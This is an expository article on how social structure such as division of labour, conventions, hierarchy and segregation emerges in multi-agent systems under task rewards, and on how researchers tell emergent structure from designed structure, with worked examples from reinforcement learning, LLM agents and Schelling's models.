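# Social structure that emerges in multi-agent systems as a side effect of optimising for a task

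## What it means for social structure to arise without being specified

A multi-agent system is a group of programs that share an environment and affect one another through their actions. Such groups often settle into lasting patterns. For example, members may divide the work, or one may give way whenever another approaches. Designers sometimes specify these patterns. In other systems they specify only a task and a way of scoring it, and the patterns form as the programs improve their scores. Researchers call a pattern emergent when it results from the programs' interaction and nobody specified it. They have reported emergent social structure in hand-written simulations since the 1970s, later in groups of learning programs, and most recently in groups of language models.

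### Agents, rewards and learning

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. This rule can be anything from a line of hand-written code to a large neural network.

In a common exercise in the field, three robots gather apples on a grid. At each step a robot can move one square, try to pick an apple beside it, or do nothing. Some apples are too heavy for one robot, so two must stand next to the apple and pick it together. The designers assign a number, called the reward, to what happens, say 1 for each apple picked and 0 otherwise. A reward that depends only on the work done, with no term for any particular social arrangement, is a task reward.

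Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A robot starts out acting at random, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to reward more probable. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at once, which changes the problem because each robot's surroundings now include other robots whose behaviour is also changing. If one robot drifts to the north end of the grid, it leaves fewer apples there, so the others get more reward in the south. Their move south then makes the north even better for the first robot. The designers also choose which robots to reward. They can give every robot a reward of 1 whenever anyone picks an apple, which makes the three a team, or reward only the robots that took part, which gives them a reason to cooperate on heavy apples and compete for light ones.

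*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a large language model plus a harness, the code around the model that writes its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. The model itself often stays fixed during a run, and the agent's behaviour changes because the text given to the model changes. The model also starts the run with whatever it learned in earlier training.

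### What counts as social structure

Social structure is a lasting pattern in how agents relate to one another. Two robots that happen to meet at an apple have no structure between them, but if two robots in a group of three team up at every heavy apple for a thousand rounds, and seldom with the third, they have a tie. If one robot always takes the heavy apples and another the light ones, the group has a division of labour. A robot that clears one corner while the others keep out of it holds a territory. Hierarchy is an ordering of agents by who yields to whom, who depends on whom, or who takes assignments from whom, and these orderings can differ within the same group.

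A convention is one of several equally good ways of acting that a group has settled on, such as passing on the left. Once everybody else passes on the left, nobody gains by passing on the right, so the convention holds without enforcement. A norm is a pattern of behaviour that agents uphold with sanctions, which are penalties or rewards for one another's behaviour. Norms usually need sanctions because agents would otherwise gain by breaking them.

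*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) separates norms that designers install from norms that arise through repeated interaction, observation and imitation. It also lists four ways norms spread: a normative advisor, role models, learning through interaction, and incentives or punishments. Norms spread by an advisor are hard to classify, because if the designers built the advisor and chose which norm it recommends, the agents may well spread that norm among themselves, but they did not originate it.

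### Emergence in the weak sense

In *Weak Emergence*, Mark Bedau (1997) defines a kind of emergence that suits computer models. He starts from a system made of parts, a rule for how the parts' states change from one moment to the next, and external conditions such as the starting state. A property of the whole system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step and observing the result.

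His plainest example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a step earlier, and a live cell survives if two or three were. The rule determines whether a five-cell figure called the R pentomino grows forever, but as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to run the game. The figure keeps changing for 1,103 steps and then settles into a region of 51 by 109 cells.

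Bedau contrasts weak emergence with strong emergence, in which the whole has a causal influence over its parts that does not reduce to anything the parts do. He finds that idea close to magic and, worse, of no apparent use to science. Weak emergence is less mysterious because, if a group of agents has a weakly emergent hierarchy, every act of yielding results from some agent's policy.

A second example of his is closer to agents with a task. In a model by Norman Packard, simulated creatures survive and reproduce by finding resources, and their genes encode how they respond to what they sense. Researchers added a gene for each creature's own mutation rate and set no target for it. The rates wandered when that gene drifted at random, but under natural selection they fell to between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred, and the population became more efficient at gathering resources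 as this happened. The researchers then scrambled every creature's behavioural genes mid-run. Mutation rates rose sharply while the population relearned how to feed itself, then later came back down. The comparison with random drift ties this pattern to success at finding food. Although the pattern is not social, a claim that links social structure to task reward needs the same kind of support.

Bedau's "only by simulation" is a strict condition, because it requires that no shortcut exists, whatever anyone happens to know. Studies of artificial agents seldom try to prove that much, and usually claim only that somebody had to run the system to find out. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) requires even less, only a global structure that nobody explicitly designed in advance and that comes from the agents' decentralised interactions.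 For social structure as a side effect, what matters is whether anyone designed it, which is separate from whether it surprises anyone. A designer can write a rank order into the code and still be surprised by its effects, and a pattern that nobody wrote in may be one that anyone could predict with pencil and paper.

### Order that nobody designed

The idea that social order can arise without a designer is much older than computers. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), Adam Ferguson wrote of institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Hierarchy is one of his examples. He argued that the first person to follow a leader did not foresee that he was setting a precedent for permanent subordination, which greedy and arrogant men would later exploit. Ferguson also warned against inferring design from outcomes. He thought the constitutions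 credited to Romulus and Lycurgus probably grew out of the situation and temper of their peoples.

The best-known later exponent is the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *Kinds of Order in Society* (1981, a reprint of a 1960s essay), he distinguishes an organization, where someone arranges the parts according to a plan, from a spontaneous order, which forms as each element responds to its own circumstances under some common rules. His main social example is the division of labour in a market. Norman Barry, in his survey *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* (Econlib), places such orders in a "third realm" between deliberate contrivance and nature.

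Hayek's physical examples are the most relevant to artificial agents. Nobody can build a crystal by placing its molecules one by one, but a chemist can create the conditions under which a crystal forms. The chemist controls the crystal's general character but not where each molecule ends up. Similarly, we can predict the general shape that iron filings form around a magnet, but not its details. Structure can therefore be specified to different degrees. A designer who sets up conditions under which some division of labour is bound to form has specified that it will exist, but may have left everything else about it open.

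The analogy with Hayek's market is limited because trained agents pursue a score that somebody wrote down, while people in a market bring their own purposes. The closest those people come to a common aim is that most prefer a larger income for a given effort. Hayek held that the pursuit of income does not by itself make the resulting order beneficial, and the same difficulty remains when agents pursue a written score.

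### Four places where designers can specify structure

The environment can favour a particular social structure before any learning has happened. If the designers give one apple-gathering robot the strength to lift anything and the other two very little strength, the weak robots depend on the strong one from the start. Similarly, resources that lie in separate patches favour territories.

The most obvious place to specify social structure is the reward. A bonus for staying in one role, or a penalty for approaching a higher-ranked agent, makes the structure part of the score. Subtler choices also matter, such as whether the whole team receives the reward for a heavy apple or only the agents that lifted it.

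Designers can specify structure in a third place, the agents themselves, by giving them different abilities or identity numbers, or by prompting one of them to manage the rest. The agents' earlier training also belongs in this category. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) grant that groups of language-model agents form conventions and communities. They remark that "emergence is cheap", since the Game of Life produces moving figures with no objective at all. In their view, such agents lack a stake. A model that learned to predict text can describe cooperation fluently without ever having had anything to lose by it.

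An experiment by Downes and his co-authors gives the argument some support. They put 540 agents from three model families into groups of four that drew on a common stock for eight periods. In one condition, each agent had a reserve and dropped out permanently if it ran out, so it had to withdraw at least 13.75 per period on average to survive. Between 22% and 32% of the agents in that condition went insolvent, depending on the model, although the system granted every request in full and one agent's withdrawals could not hurt another. When asked afterwards how they would respond to others' behaviour, none of the 540 described a free rider's strategy. Downes and his co-authors think the agents were following the cooperative script in the scenario's description rather than the payoffs the system applied. They concede that the environment contained no real conflict of interest, so there was nothing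 to free-ride on, and that other explanations remain open. Still, the run is unlikely to have produced this kind of restraint, because the scenario's description already contained the cooperative script, and earlier training may have made the agents readier to follow it.

The last place where structure can be built in is the means of interaction: who can message whom, in what order agents act, and whether they can punish or vote. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) covers 626 agents on the Pilot Protocol, which supplies addresses, encryption and a way to establish trust but does not prescribe which agents should form relationships. The network nonetheless developed hubs and clusters of agents with similar capabilities. The paper concludes that such structures are robust attractors, not artefacts of any particular design, but one network on one protocol is too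 little evidence for that conclusion. A protocol that made well-connected agents easier to find, for instance, would favour hubs without specifying them. Ruling out such effects requires tests, such as rerunning the system with one component removed.

### Two agents and two jobs

A very small example shows a division of labour forming under a reward that has no term for it. Two agents each choose between job A and job B. The first chooses A with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*. The team earns 1 if they cover both jobs and 0 if they both do the same one. There are two ways to succeed, so the expected reward is

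R = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Suppose each agent learns by gradient ascent, adjusting its own probability in the direction that raises R. The slope of R is 1 − 2*q* with respect to *p* and 1 − 2*p* with respect to *q*. If the second agent favours A (*q* above 0.5), the first agent's slope is negative, so it shifts towards B. Each agent therefore moves away from the action the other favours.

Both slopes are zero at p = q = 0.5, where each agent chooses by coin toss and the team earns 0.5 on average. If we write p = 0.5 + x and q = 0.5 + y, the reward becomes R = 0.5 − 2xy. When the agents shift in the same direction, xy is positive and the reward falls, but the reward rises if they shift in opposite directions. The point is therefore a saddle point, a peak along one line and a valley along another, and the agents stay there only until a small disturbance moves them away.

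The first agent starts with a probability of 0.55 and the second with 0.5. At every step, each agent moves its probability by a tenth of its slope, keeping it between 0 and 1.

| Step | p (first agent does A) | q (second agent does A) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.570 | 0.446 | 0.508 |
| 10 | 0.657 | 0.348 | 0.548 |
| 15 | 0.886 | 0.116 | 0.797 |
| 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

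At the first step, the first agent does not change its probabilities, because its partner is still equally likely to choose either job, so both jobs are equally good. The second agent shifts slightly towards B because its partner leans slightly towards A. That gives the first agent a reason to lean further towards A, and so on. The gap between the two probabilities grows by 20% a step until each agent has one job and keeps it.

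Agents that start exactly equal do not specialise. If both begin with a probability of 0.8, both slopes are −0.6, so their probabilities fall together and settle at 0.5. The gap between them grows by 20% of its size each step, so a gap of zero stays zero. In real training, noise moves the agents off this saddle point. Each agent estimates its slope from a limited sample of random actions, so the estimates differ slightly, and a gap of one part in a million grows to full specialisation in about 76 steps. Which agent ends up with job A depends on the random difference that separated them.

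In *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, Singh, Kearns and Mansour analysed learners of this type for all two-player, two-action games. They proved that the strategies either settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, or keep moving while average payoffs approach those of a Nash equilibrium. In the two-job game, the coin-tossing point is a Nash equilibrium, as are the two specialised arrangements, but it is unstable if the agents' policies can diverge from each other.

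They cannot when every agent runs a copy of the same trained policy, a common design that forces p = q. The reward is then 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) covers the general case and expects identical policies to be common because of mass-produced robots and shared pretraining. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordination after training, computes the chance that an agent collides with another when N indistinguishable agents all choose at random. This chance is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which rises from one half for two agents towards about 63% as the team grows.

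Designers can break the tie in several ways, which differ in how much they specify. They can give the agents identity numbers or fixed roles, and the agents can then learn a convention such as "number one does A". *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026), which studies the two-job game under the name XOR, discusses letting agents act in turn, so that the later one sees what the earlier one did. It also describes a method in which each agent draws and broadcasts a random string of bits, and the order of the strings decides who does what. With this method, the designers specify how ties are broken but leave the outcome to chance.

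The reward partly specifies the division of labour, because the agents receive it only when their two actions differ. To be rewarded, they must split the jobs in each round, but they need not split them the same way every time. Agents that remembered the previous round could swap jobs each time and receive the same reward. The lasting division, in which one agent always does A, comes from the reward together with the form of the policies, since an agent that consists of a single probability cannot take turns. A few lines of algebra are enough to work out the whole process, so it fails Bedau's strict test even though no designer assigned anyone a job.

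### Three senses of "side effect"

Calling social structure a side effect of optimisation can mean that the structure raises the task reward even though nobody specified it. In the two-job game, for example, specialisation raises the team's reward from 0.5 to 1, and the slopes show that optimising the reward leads to it.

It can also mean that the reward is the same whichever of several structures arises. If swapping two agents' jobs leaves the reward unchanged, optimising explains why they divide the labour but not why each has the job it has. Conventions are like this by definition, so explaining a particular convention requires the history of the run.

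The structure may also persist when it does not help. Suppose the team specialises with the first agent on B and the second on A, and the work then changes so that this arrangement earns only 0.6, while the reverse would earn 1. Neither agent can raise the payoff alone, because if only one switches, both do the same job and earn nothing. Both slopes therefore hold the agents where they are. A pair can also reach the worse arrangement during the original learning. With these payoffs, a pair that starts at p = 0.3 and q = 0.7 climbs steadily to it. *Position* describes a related failure in teams with fixed roles, which become outdated when the best assignment depends on something that no single agent can observe. An observer who saw only the finished team, with its stable roles and steady 0.6, would have no reason to suspect that swapping the two agents would earn 1.

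## How to tell emergent structure from designed structure

Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems in software and robots, ran into this problem in the 1990s, when they were calling almost any unexpected behaviour "emergent". In 1999, *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, by Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, proposed a test that a system should pass before being called emergent.

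### Design, observation and surprise

One test of emergence is based on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which replaces a definition with an observer's judgement. The test involves a designer and an observer, who can be the same person. Under the design clause, the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts in a language, L1. Under the observation clause, the observer knows this design fully but describes the behaviour of the whole system over time in a language, L2. The surprise clause holds if L1 and L2 differ and the causal link between the interactions described in L1 and the behaviour described in L2 is not obvious to the observer.

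Simulated wasps pass the test for emergence because each wasp places bricks by looking up the surrounding bricks in a table, yet an observer describes the result as nest architecture. Langton's ant also passes. It walks on a grid, turns left on black cells and right on white ones, and repaints each cell it lands on. Eventually it builds a "highway", a repeating strip that extends indefinitely. A wall-following robot fails because it is programmed to avoid obstacles and seek walls, and anyone who knows these two behaviours can work out that it will follow walls.

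The fourth case is a flock of simulated birds that steer by three rules: keep clear of neighbours, match their heading and move towards their average position. Ronald and colleagues judged that the flock was clearly emergent when it first appeared in 1987. They conceded that by 1999 one could argue it no longer passed the test, because the technique had become routine in computer graphics.

The two-job game from the previous section fails the test too, at least for anyone who has followed the algebra.

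### Surprise that fades and surprise that lasts

The flocking verdict shows an obvious weakness in this test, because the birds behaved the same way in 1999 as in 1987 and only the audience had changed. Ronald and colleagues partly anticipated this. They wrote that people are easily surprised, so the question is how hard it is to close the gap between the two languages once one thinks about it. They also suggested that experimenters could write down their expectations before a run, which would turn surprise into a failed prediction that others can check.

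In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) developed the point about fading. A mail cart that follows painted lines should produce "unsurprise". Their example of "unsurprising surprise" is an imaginary robot whose controller evolved by selection until it cleared 72% of the litter from an office floor. Its designer expects it to work but cannot explain its strange trajectories in terms of sensors and motors, and is amazed again at every attempt. "Surprising surprise" leaves the observer completely taken aback. Their earlier paper, *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, gives an example of this going wrong, in which a face scanner recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3% at city hall.

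Lasting surprise is a better criterion than a first impression, but it still depends on how well people understand the system. Ronald and Sipper themselves say that emergence subsides as engineers come to understand a process. More usefully, they mention in passing that designers usually write the goal of an evolutionary process in the observer's language. The litter robot's designer selected for clean floors, but nobody specified the robot's trajectories. Both are surprising, so surprise cannot distinguish what was specified from what was not.

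In *A Turing test for emergence*, Boschetti and Gray prefer control to surprise as a criterion for emergence. Some patterns, such as the moving figures in the Game of Life, matter only to an outside observer, and nobody can steer them except by changing the underlying rules. Other patterns affect what happens inside the system. For example, traders respond to a market price that their own trades produced, so somebody who shifts the price changes what they do next. The same distinction applies to rank. Researchers can compute a ranking from contests even among agents that ignore rank. But if agents give way according to rank, changing an agent's apparent rank should change how the others treat it.

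### Two ways to write a network into the reward

Specification comes in degrees, and two studies that both describe their results as emergent show how far apart the degrees can be.

Haeri, Ahmadzadeh and Jerath (2022), in *Reward-Sharing Relational Networks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have the user write the social network directly into the rewards. The user fills in a table of weights, in which *w*ᵢⱼ is how much agent *i* "cares about" agent *j*. With three agents, agent *i* then trains on the combined reward

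r̄ᵢ = r₁^(wᵢ₁) × r₂^(wᵢ₂) × r₃^(wᵢ₃),

where rⱼ is what agent *j* earns for being close to a landmark. A weight of zero removes an agent from the product. There were three landmarks, any agent could use any of them, and agent 3 moved more slowly than the others.

Haeri and colleagues trained the group under six tables of weights. When each agent gave weight only to itself, the fast agents took landmarks and shoved agent 3 away from a nearby landmark if agent 3 was in the way. When every agent weighted all three equally, agent 2 learned to push agent 3 towards a landmark before going to its own. When all three gave weight only to agent 3, the fast agents helped it to a landmark and then hovered around it or wandered off.

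Pushing appears in neither the table nor the reward, but in the group where everyone cares about everyone, the reward almost requires some agent to help agent 3. An agent earns nothing when it is 0.2 or more from the nearest landmark, so one stranded agent reduces the whole product to zero. The reward leaves open only who helps and how. The shoving in the self-interested group is a better candidate for a side effect, since each agent earned only from its own position. Haeri and colleagues also studied a group where agent 1 cared only about agent 2, agent 2 only about agent 3, and agent 3 only about agent 1. They expected agent 1 to push agent 2 to a landmark once agent 3 had reached one, but it never did.

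Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Social Structure Emergence*, pay agents for ties and leave the shape of the network open. A hundred agents start in a ring. At each step, every agent adds a link to somebody two links away, and its reward is the increase in

w × bonding capital + (1 − w) × bridging capital.

An agent's bonding capital is the share of time that a walker spends at the agent's direct contacts if it starts at the agent, follows links at random and occasionally jumps back to the start. This share is large when the contacts are also linked to each other. An agent's bridging capital measures how many of the shortest paths between other agents run through it.

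With *w* = 1 for everyone, the network formed communities, which are dense clusters with few links between them. With *w* = 0 it became a small world, where contacts cluster but a short path joins almost any two agents. To get a third structure, a core with a periphery, Chen and colleagues picked 10, 20 or 30 agents as the "expected core". They gave these agents weights between 1/1000 and 1/100 and all the others a weight of 1, and looked for the weights that produced the clearest core.

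The structure in the last case was largely specified, because the experimenters chose the core's members and then tuned the payoffs until a core appeared. Communities are also close to what bonding capital rewards, but on a larger scale. The small world is more interesting because each agent is rewarded for being on other agents' shortest paths, and the links it builds to get there also shorten everyone's paths, which no agent is rewarded for.

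The comparison is also flawed because the baseline networks grew by linking each agent to a random other agent, while the learning agents could link only to a contact's contact. Such a link always closes a triangle, so the rule produces some of the clustering regardless of what the agents learn. A baseline of random links between agents two steps apart would show how much clustering the rule produces on its own.

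### Indirect specification

A stronger objection to both studies is that anyone who builds a world that rewards a structure has indirectly specified that structure. If heavy apples need two robots and the score counts apples, the designers have required partnerships just as if they had written "form pairs" in the code. Boschetti and Gray make a more general argument. They compare a program to Euclid's geometry, where Pythagoras' theorem follows from the axioms and adds no information to them. They argue that a computer model's output is likewise already implicit in its code and inputs, unless the program interacts with the outside world.

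The general version of the argument is too broad. Everything in a closed simulation, including its bugs, follows from its code and random numbers. If that made everything "specified", the word could no longer distinguish the ring that Chen and colleagues coded from the small-world network they found afterwards. The narrower version, about incentives, is harder to dismiss.

A designer can choose an incentive without foreseeing or wanting the structure it produces. That matters for questions of intent, but as a criterion for emergence it has the same defect as surprise. Two laboratories could run identical code and get the same hierarchy, which would count as specified in the laboratory that expected it and emergent in the one that didn't. The criterion would also classify more structure as emergent when the designer was careless.

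One way to tell emergent structure from designed structure is to measure how much the incentive leaves open, which is a fact about the system. Suppose ten agents face ten different jobs and the team earns 1 only if it covers them all. All 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign one agent to each job earn the same reward. Specifying the assignment a team has settled on takes about 22 bits, and the reward supplies none of them. If the team instead earned 1 only when agent 1 did job 1, agent 2 did job 2 and so on, the reward would supply all 22. The first reward therefore builds in the division of work, but not who does which job.

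In a disputed experiment on conventions among language models, agents met in random pairs and each picked an option from a list. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. Whole populations came to agree on one option, although the scoring favoured none. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argued in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agreement had been specified in other ways. A hard-coded rule cut each agent's options down to the last one that had matched, and the models had probably read about such games in training. When Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, most recognised a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice is a good strategy, but fewer could predict where the population would end up.

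The experimenters' response, *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), calls a convention emergent in the strict sense if agents have purely local incentives and no central institution, so that any agreement across the population is an unintended consequence. When questioned, the models all answered that they were playing a single partner. An agent acting on that assumption should keep using the first option that succeeds. If every agent did so, different pairs would settle on different options and the population would never agree. Small committed minorities could also overturn an established convention, which would not happen if the models were reproducing a memorised outcome.

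That is good evidence against the idea that the models were replaying a known result, but weaker evidence against the idea that they were following a habit they already had. Barrie and Törnberg point out that very simple agents with a similar update rule also converge, so the models may have needed little more than a tendency to repeat what worked. The update rule and earlier training can plausibly explain why populations agree, but neither determines which option they agree on in a given run.

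### What each check can rule out

The easiest way to check whether a structure was designed is to read the reward, the prompts and the code, and sometimes that is enough. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave groups of ten language-model agents a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, the numbers have to add up to a hidden target, and the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents developed the most distinct roles under one of three prompts, which tells each agent to consider what roles the others might be playing, gives "guessing higher or lower" as an example, and asks the agent to complement the group. So Riedl specified that there should be roles, but not which agent should take each one.

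On an open platform, the audit has to include the people behind the agents. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, became famous when its agents seemed to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) examined the timing of the posts. The agents' software activated them at regular intervals, so a person who prompted an agent between those times would make its posting less regular. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classed the 15.3% of agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. None of six viral phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent.

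The lower threshold is probably too strict. An agent that wakes on schedule and posts with probability *s* each time has a ratio of √(1 − s), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. But random skipping cannot push the ratio above 1, so the larger group needs another explanation. Human prompting is the obvious one, although an unreliable server would also raise the ratio that far.

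Ablation, a rerun with one ingredient removed, can reveal designed structure that a reader of the code would miss. The six tables of Haeri and colleagues work as ablations. The helping disappears without the weights that tie the fast agents' rewards to agent 3, so it depended on the network that the user wrote. The shoving occurs even without those weights. An ablation that changes nothing is easy to misread, because if either of two ingredients is enough to produce a structure, removing only one leaves the structure in place. Removing something essential, such as the agents' ability to see one another, may just leave them unable to do the task.

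Changing the payoffs tests whether the task explains the structure. In the two-job game, suppose the team earns 1 when both agents do the *same* job. The reward becomes R = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), its slopes are 2*q* − 1 and 2*p* − 1, and the pair that started at 0.55 and 0.5 now both drift to job A. The division of labour disappears, so it was a response to the payoffs. Researchers should change the payoffs at the start of some runs and in the middle of others. A settled pair can keep its old jobs even when swapping them would earn more reward, so mid-run changes alone could wrongly suggest that payoffs were irrelevant. If a structure forms from the start even though it lowers the agents' reward, something other than the payoffs must explain it. For language models, earlier training is an obvious candidate.

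Rerunning a system from the same starting state with different random choices guards against reading too much into one run, but it does not by itself distinguish emergent structure from designed structure. If a prompt names one agent as manager, that agent will probably be in charge in every run. A convention suggests emergence when every run produces one, but not always the same one. Reruns also reveal patterns that can't be seen in a single run. For example, Flint Ashery and colleagues found that populations favoured some options over others even when agents tested alone had no preference.

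### A null model for lasting pairs

If the same two agents team up in several reruns, the recurrence may still be luck. A null model is a calculation of how much structure chance alone would produce. Suppose 50 agents run ten times from the same start and each run ends with 20 lasting pairs, an illustrative figure. Fifty agents make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 possible pairs. If the lasting pairs form at random, any given pair has a probability of p = 20/1,225, or about 1.6%, of being among them in one run. The expected number of pairs that last in exactly *m* of the ten runs is

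1,225 × C(10, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)^(10 − m),

where C(10, m) is the number of ways to choose *m* runs out of ten.

| Runs in which the pair lasts | Expected number of pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,039 |
| 1 | 172 |
| 2 | 12.9 |
| 3 or more | 0.6 |

A dozen pairs that recur in two runs are therefore no evidence of anything beyond chance. A single pair that recurs in three runs is only weak evidence, because chance produces at least one such pair in roughly 44% of experiments. Five or more pairs recurring in three runs would happen by chance in about one in 2,800 experiments, so they would need another explanation.

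Some agents form more lasting ties than others, and this alone may make pairs recur more often than predicted by a null model that treats all agents as equally likely to form them. Suppose each of ten runs produces 20 lasting pairs, all formed at random among the same 20 talkative agents out of 50. Each of the 190 possible pairs among them then has a 10.5% chance of forming in a given run, and about 15 should recur in three or more runs, even though no agent prefers any particular partner. A stricter null model shuffles the partners but keeps each agent's number of lasting ties. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of null model to 50 language-model agents over ten runs, and the results exceeded the stricter model's predictions only in the reference setup.

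Even a pair that beats both may result from the designers' choices. If they gave the two agents compatible personalities and reused them in every run, the pair will keep re-forming for that reason.

### Information that only the group carries

Counting pairs works for measuring ties between agents, but coordination in a group of ten may not be visible in any single pair. Some recent measures therefore use information theory. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces one's uncertainty about Y. The outcome of a fair coin toss carries one bit of information.

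Take the two-job game again, with both agents choosing by coin toss, and let Y be whether they cover both jobs. Knowing the first agent's choice does not help to predict Y, and neither does knowing the second's. Knowing both determines it. The full bit is synergistic, meaning that it is available only from the two together. In general, what two sources tell us about a target splits into four parts:

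I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes, meaning information available only from sources in combination. With two sources, researchers can measure how much information each carries alone and how much both carry together. They need a further definition to divide this information into four components (redundant, unique to each source, and synergistic). A common choice sets the redundant component equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that their theory does not determine this choice, or what counts as a part, a target or a timescale.

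For the guessing game, Riedl used a simpler score that works for groups of any size:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(Xₙ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)].

Here V is the group's error, the distance of its total from the target, and Xₖ is agent *k*'s guess measured against an equal share of the target. S is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the summed contributions of the agents' separate guesses do.

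Suppose ten identical agents swing together between guessing too high and too low. Each agent's guess alone predicts the next result perfectly, so S = 1 − 10 = −9. Now suppose two agents choose by coin toss, but with the tosses linked so that their choices match in every other round, and let V be whether they match. Neither choice alone predicts the next V, but the current V predicts it perfectly, so S = 1 − 0 = 1. Once the two-job team has specialised, nothing varies, so every term is zero and S = 0. The score therefore detects coordination in progress but misses a fixed division of labour, which is a problem for anyone using it to detect social structure.

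Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data. Swapping guesses among agents within a round keeps the group's total but destroys any lasting roles. Shifting the agents' sequences in time relative to one another keeps each agent's habits but disrupts how the agents adjust to one another. He also built a null model from naive agents that always guess the midpoint of the remaining range. Groups of these agents oscillate, and they succeed only if the target is divisible by the number of agents.

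Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. One gave only the game's instructions, another added a personality for each agent, and the third added a personality and a request to think about the others' roles. The pooled scores were above zero under all three. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone should produce, so this evidence depends entirely on pooling. A second measure, of how well two agents' present guesses jointly predict their next ones, picked out 32% of groups. Success rates did not differ significantly between prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better, which fits a task where agents must share an aim and still guess differently.

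Results on the second measure depend on how the data are processed. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and corrected for simple trends over time, groups under the first two prompts passed and those under the third did not. When he corrected for the naive agents' behaviour instead, only groups under the third prompt passed. He regards that as the stricter comparison, because it removes whatever agents would do by following the feedback independently. If he is right, only the groups he had asked to complement one another showed coordination on this measure.

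## Simulated societies with hand-written rules: segregation, wealth and class

A designer's specification is easiest to check when each agent follows a hand-written rule, because the whole rule fits in a sentence or two. Social scientists built such systems long before learning agents were practical, some using only coins and paper. Three of the best known produced segregated neighbourhoods, unequal wealth and a class system, although none of these outcomes appears in any agent's rule.

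### Segregation from mild preferences

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how far individual choices about neighbours could separate two groups without any organised exclusion. He began with 35 pluses and 35 zeros in random order along a line. A symbol's neighbours are the four on either side of it, or fewer near an end, and it is content if at least half of them are of its own kind. Going from left to right, each discontented symbol squeezes in at the nearest place where it would be content. Symbols that became discontented in the meantime then get their turn. The first line below shows the start and the second the result of one round, with X for a plus and O for a zero.

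```
OXOOOXXOXOOXXOOXXXOXXOXXOOXXOOXXOOXXOXOXOOXXXOXXOOOOOXXXOOOXOOXXOXOXXO
OOOOOOOOXXXXOXXXXXXXXXOOOOXXOOOXOXOXXXOXXXXXXXXXOOOOOOOOOOOOOOOOXXXXXX
```

The plus in second place moves first. Only one of its five neighbours is a plus. The nearest place that satisfies it is six symbols to the right, between the eighth and ninth symbols, where four of its eight neighbours are pluses. The move also gives the plus in twelfth place a fourth like neighbour, so that plus no longer needs to move.

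At the start 26 symbols are discontented. After one round eight are, and after a second none are. The line then has six solid blocks averaging about 12 symbols, and 81.5% of all neighbours are alike, although the rule required only half for each symbol. Thirty of the 70 symbols have no neighbour of the other kind. The moves produce this segregation, because a symbol only goes where its own kind is already numerous, and its arrival makes that place better for its own kind and worse for the other. The preferences alone do not require it, since strict alternation would also have satisfied them except near the ends of the line.

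Schelling then used a board of 13 by 16 squares, about a third of them empty, and counted the occupants of the eight surrounding squares as an agent's neighbours. The rule was again that at least half of an agent's neighbours had to be of its own type.

| | Random start | After the moves |
|---|---|---|
| Like neighbours, average zero | 53% | 83% |
| Like neighbours, average star | 46% | 80% |
| Agents with no unlike neighbour | 13 of 138 | 54 of 138 |

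On Schelling's own boards, requiring about a third of each piece's neighbours to be like it produced only slight segregation, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one, although later accounts sometimes give a third as the level needed for strong segregation. Requiring half or more produced a ratio above four to one, with most of the increase between 35% and 50%. His samples were small and he moved the pieces by hand, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

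A rule about like neighbours already specifies some clustering indirectly, but another of Schelling's results is less directly tied to the rule. When he made the stars more demanding than the zeros, the stars settled in a territory with 17% of its squares empty and the zeros in one with 37% empty, although no agent had a preference about density or territory.

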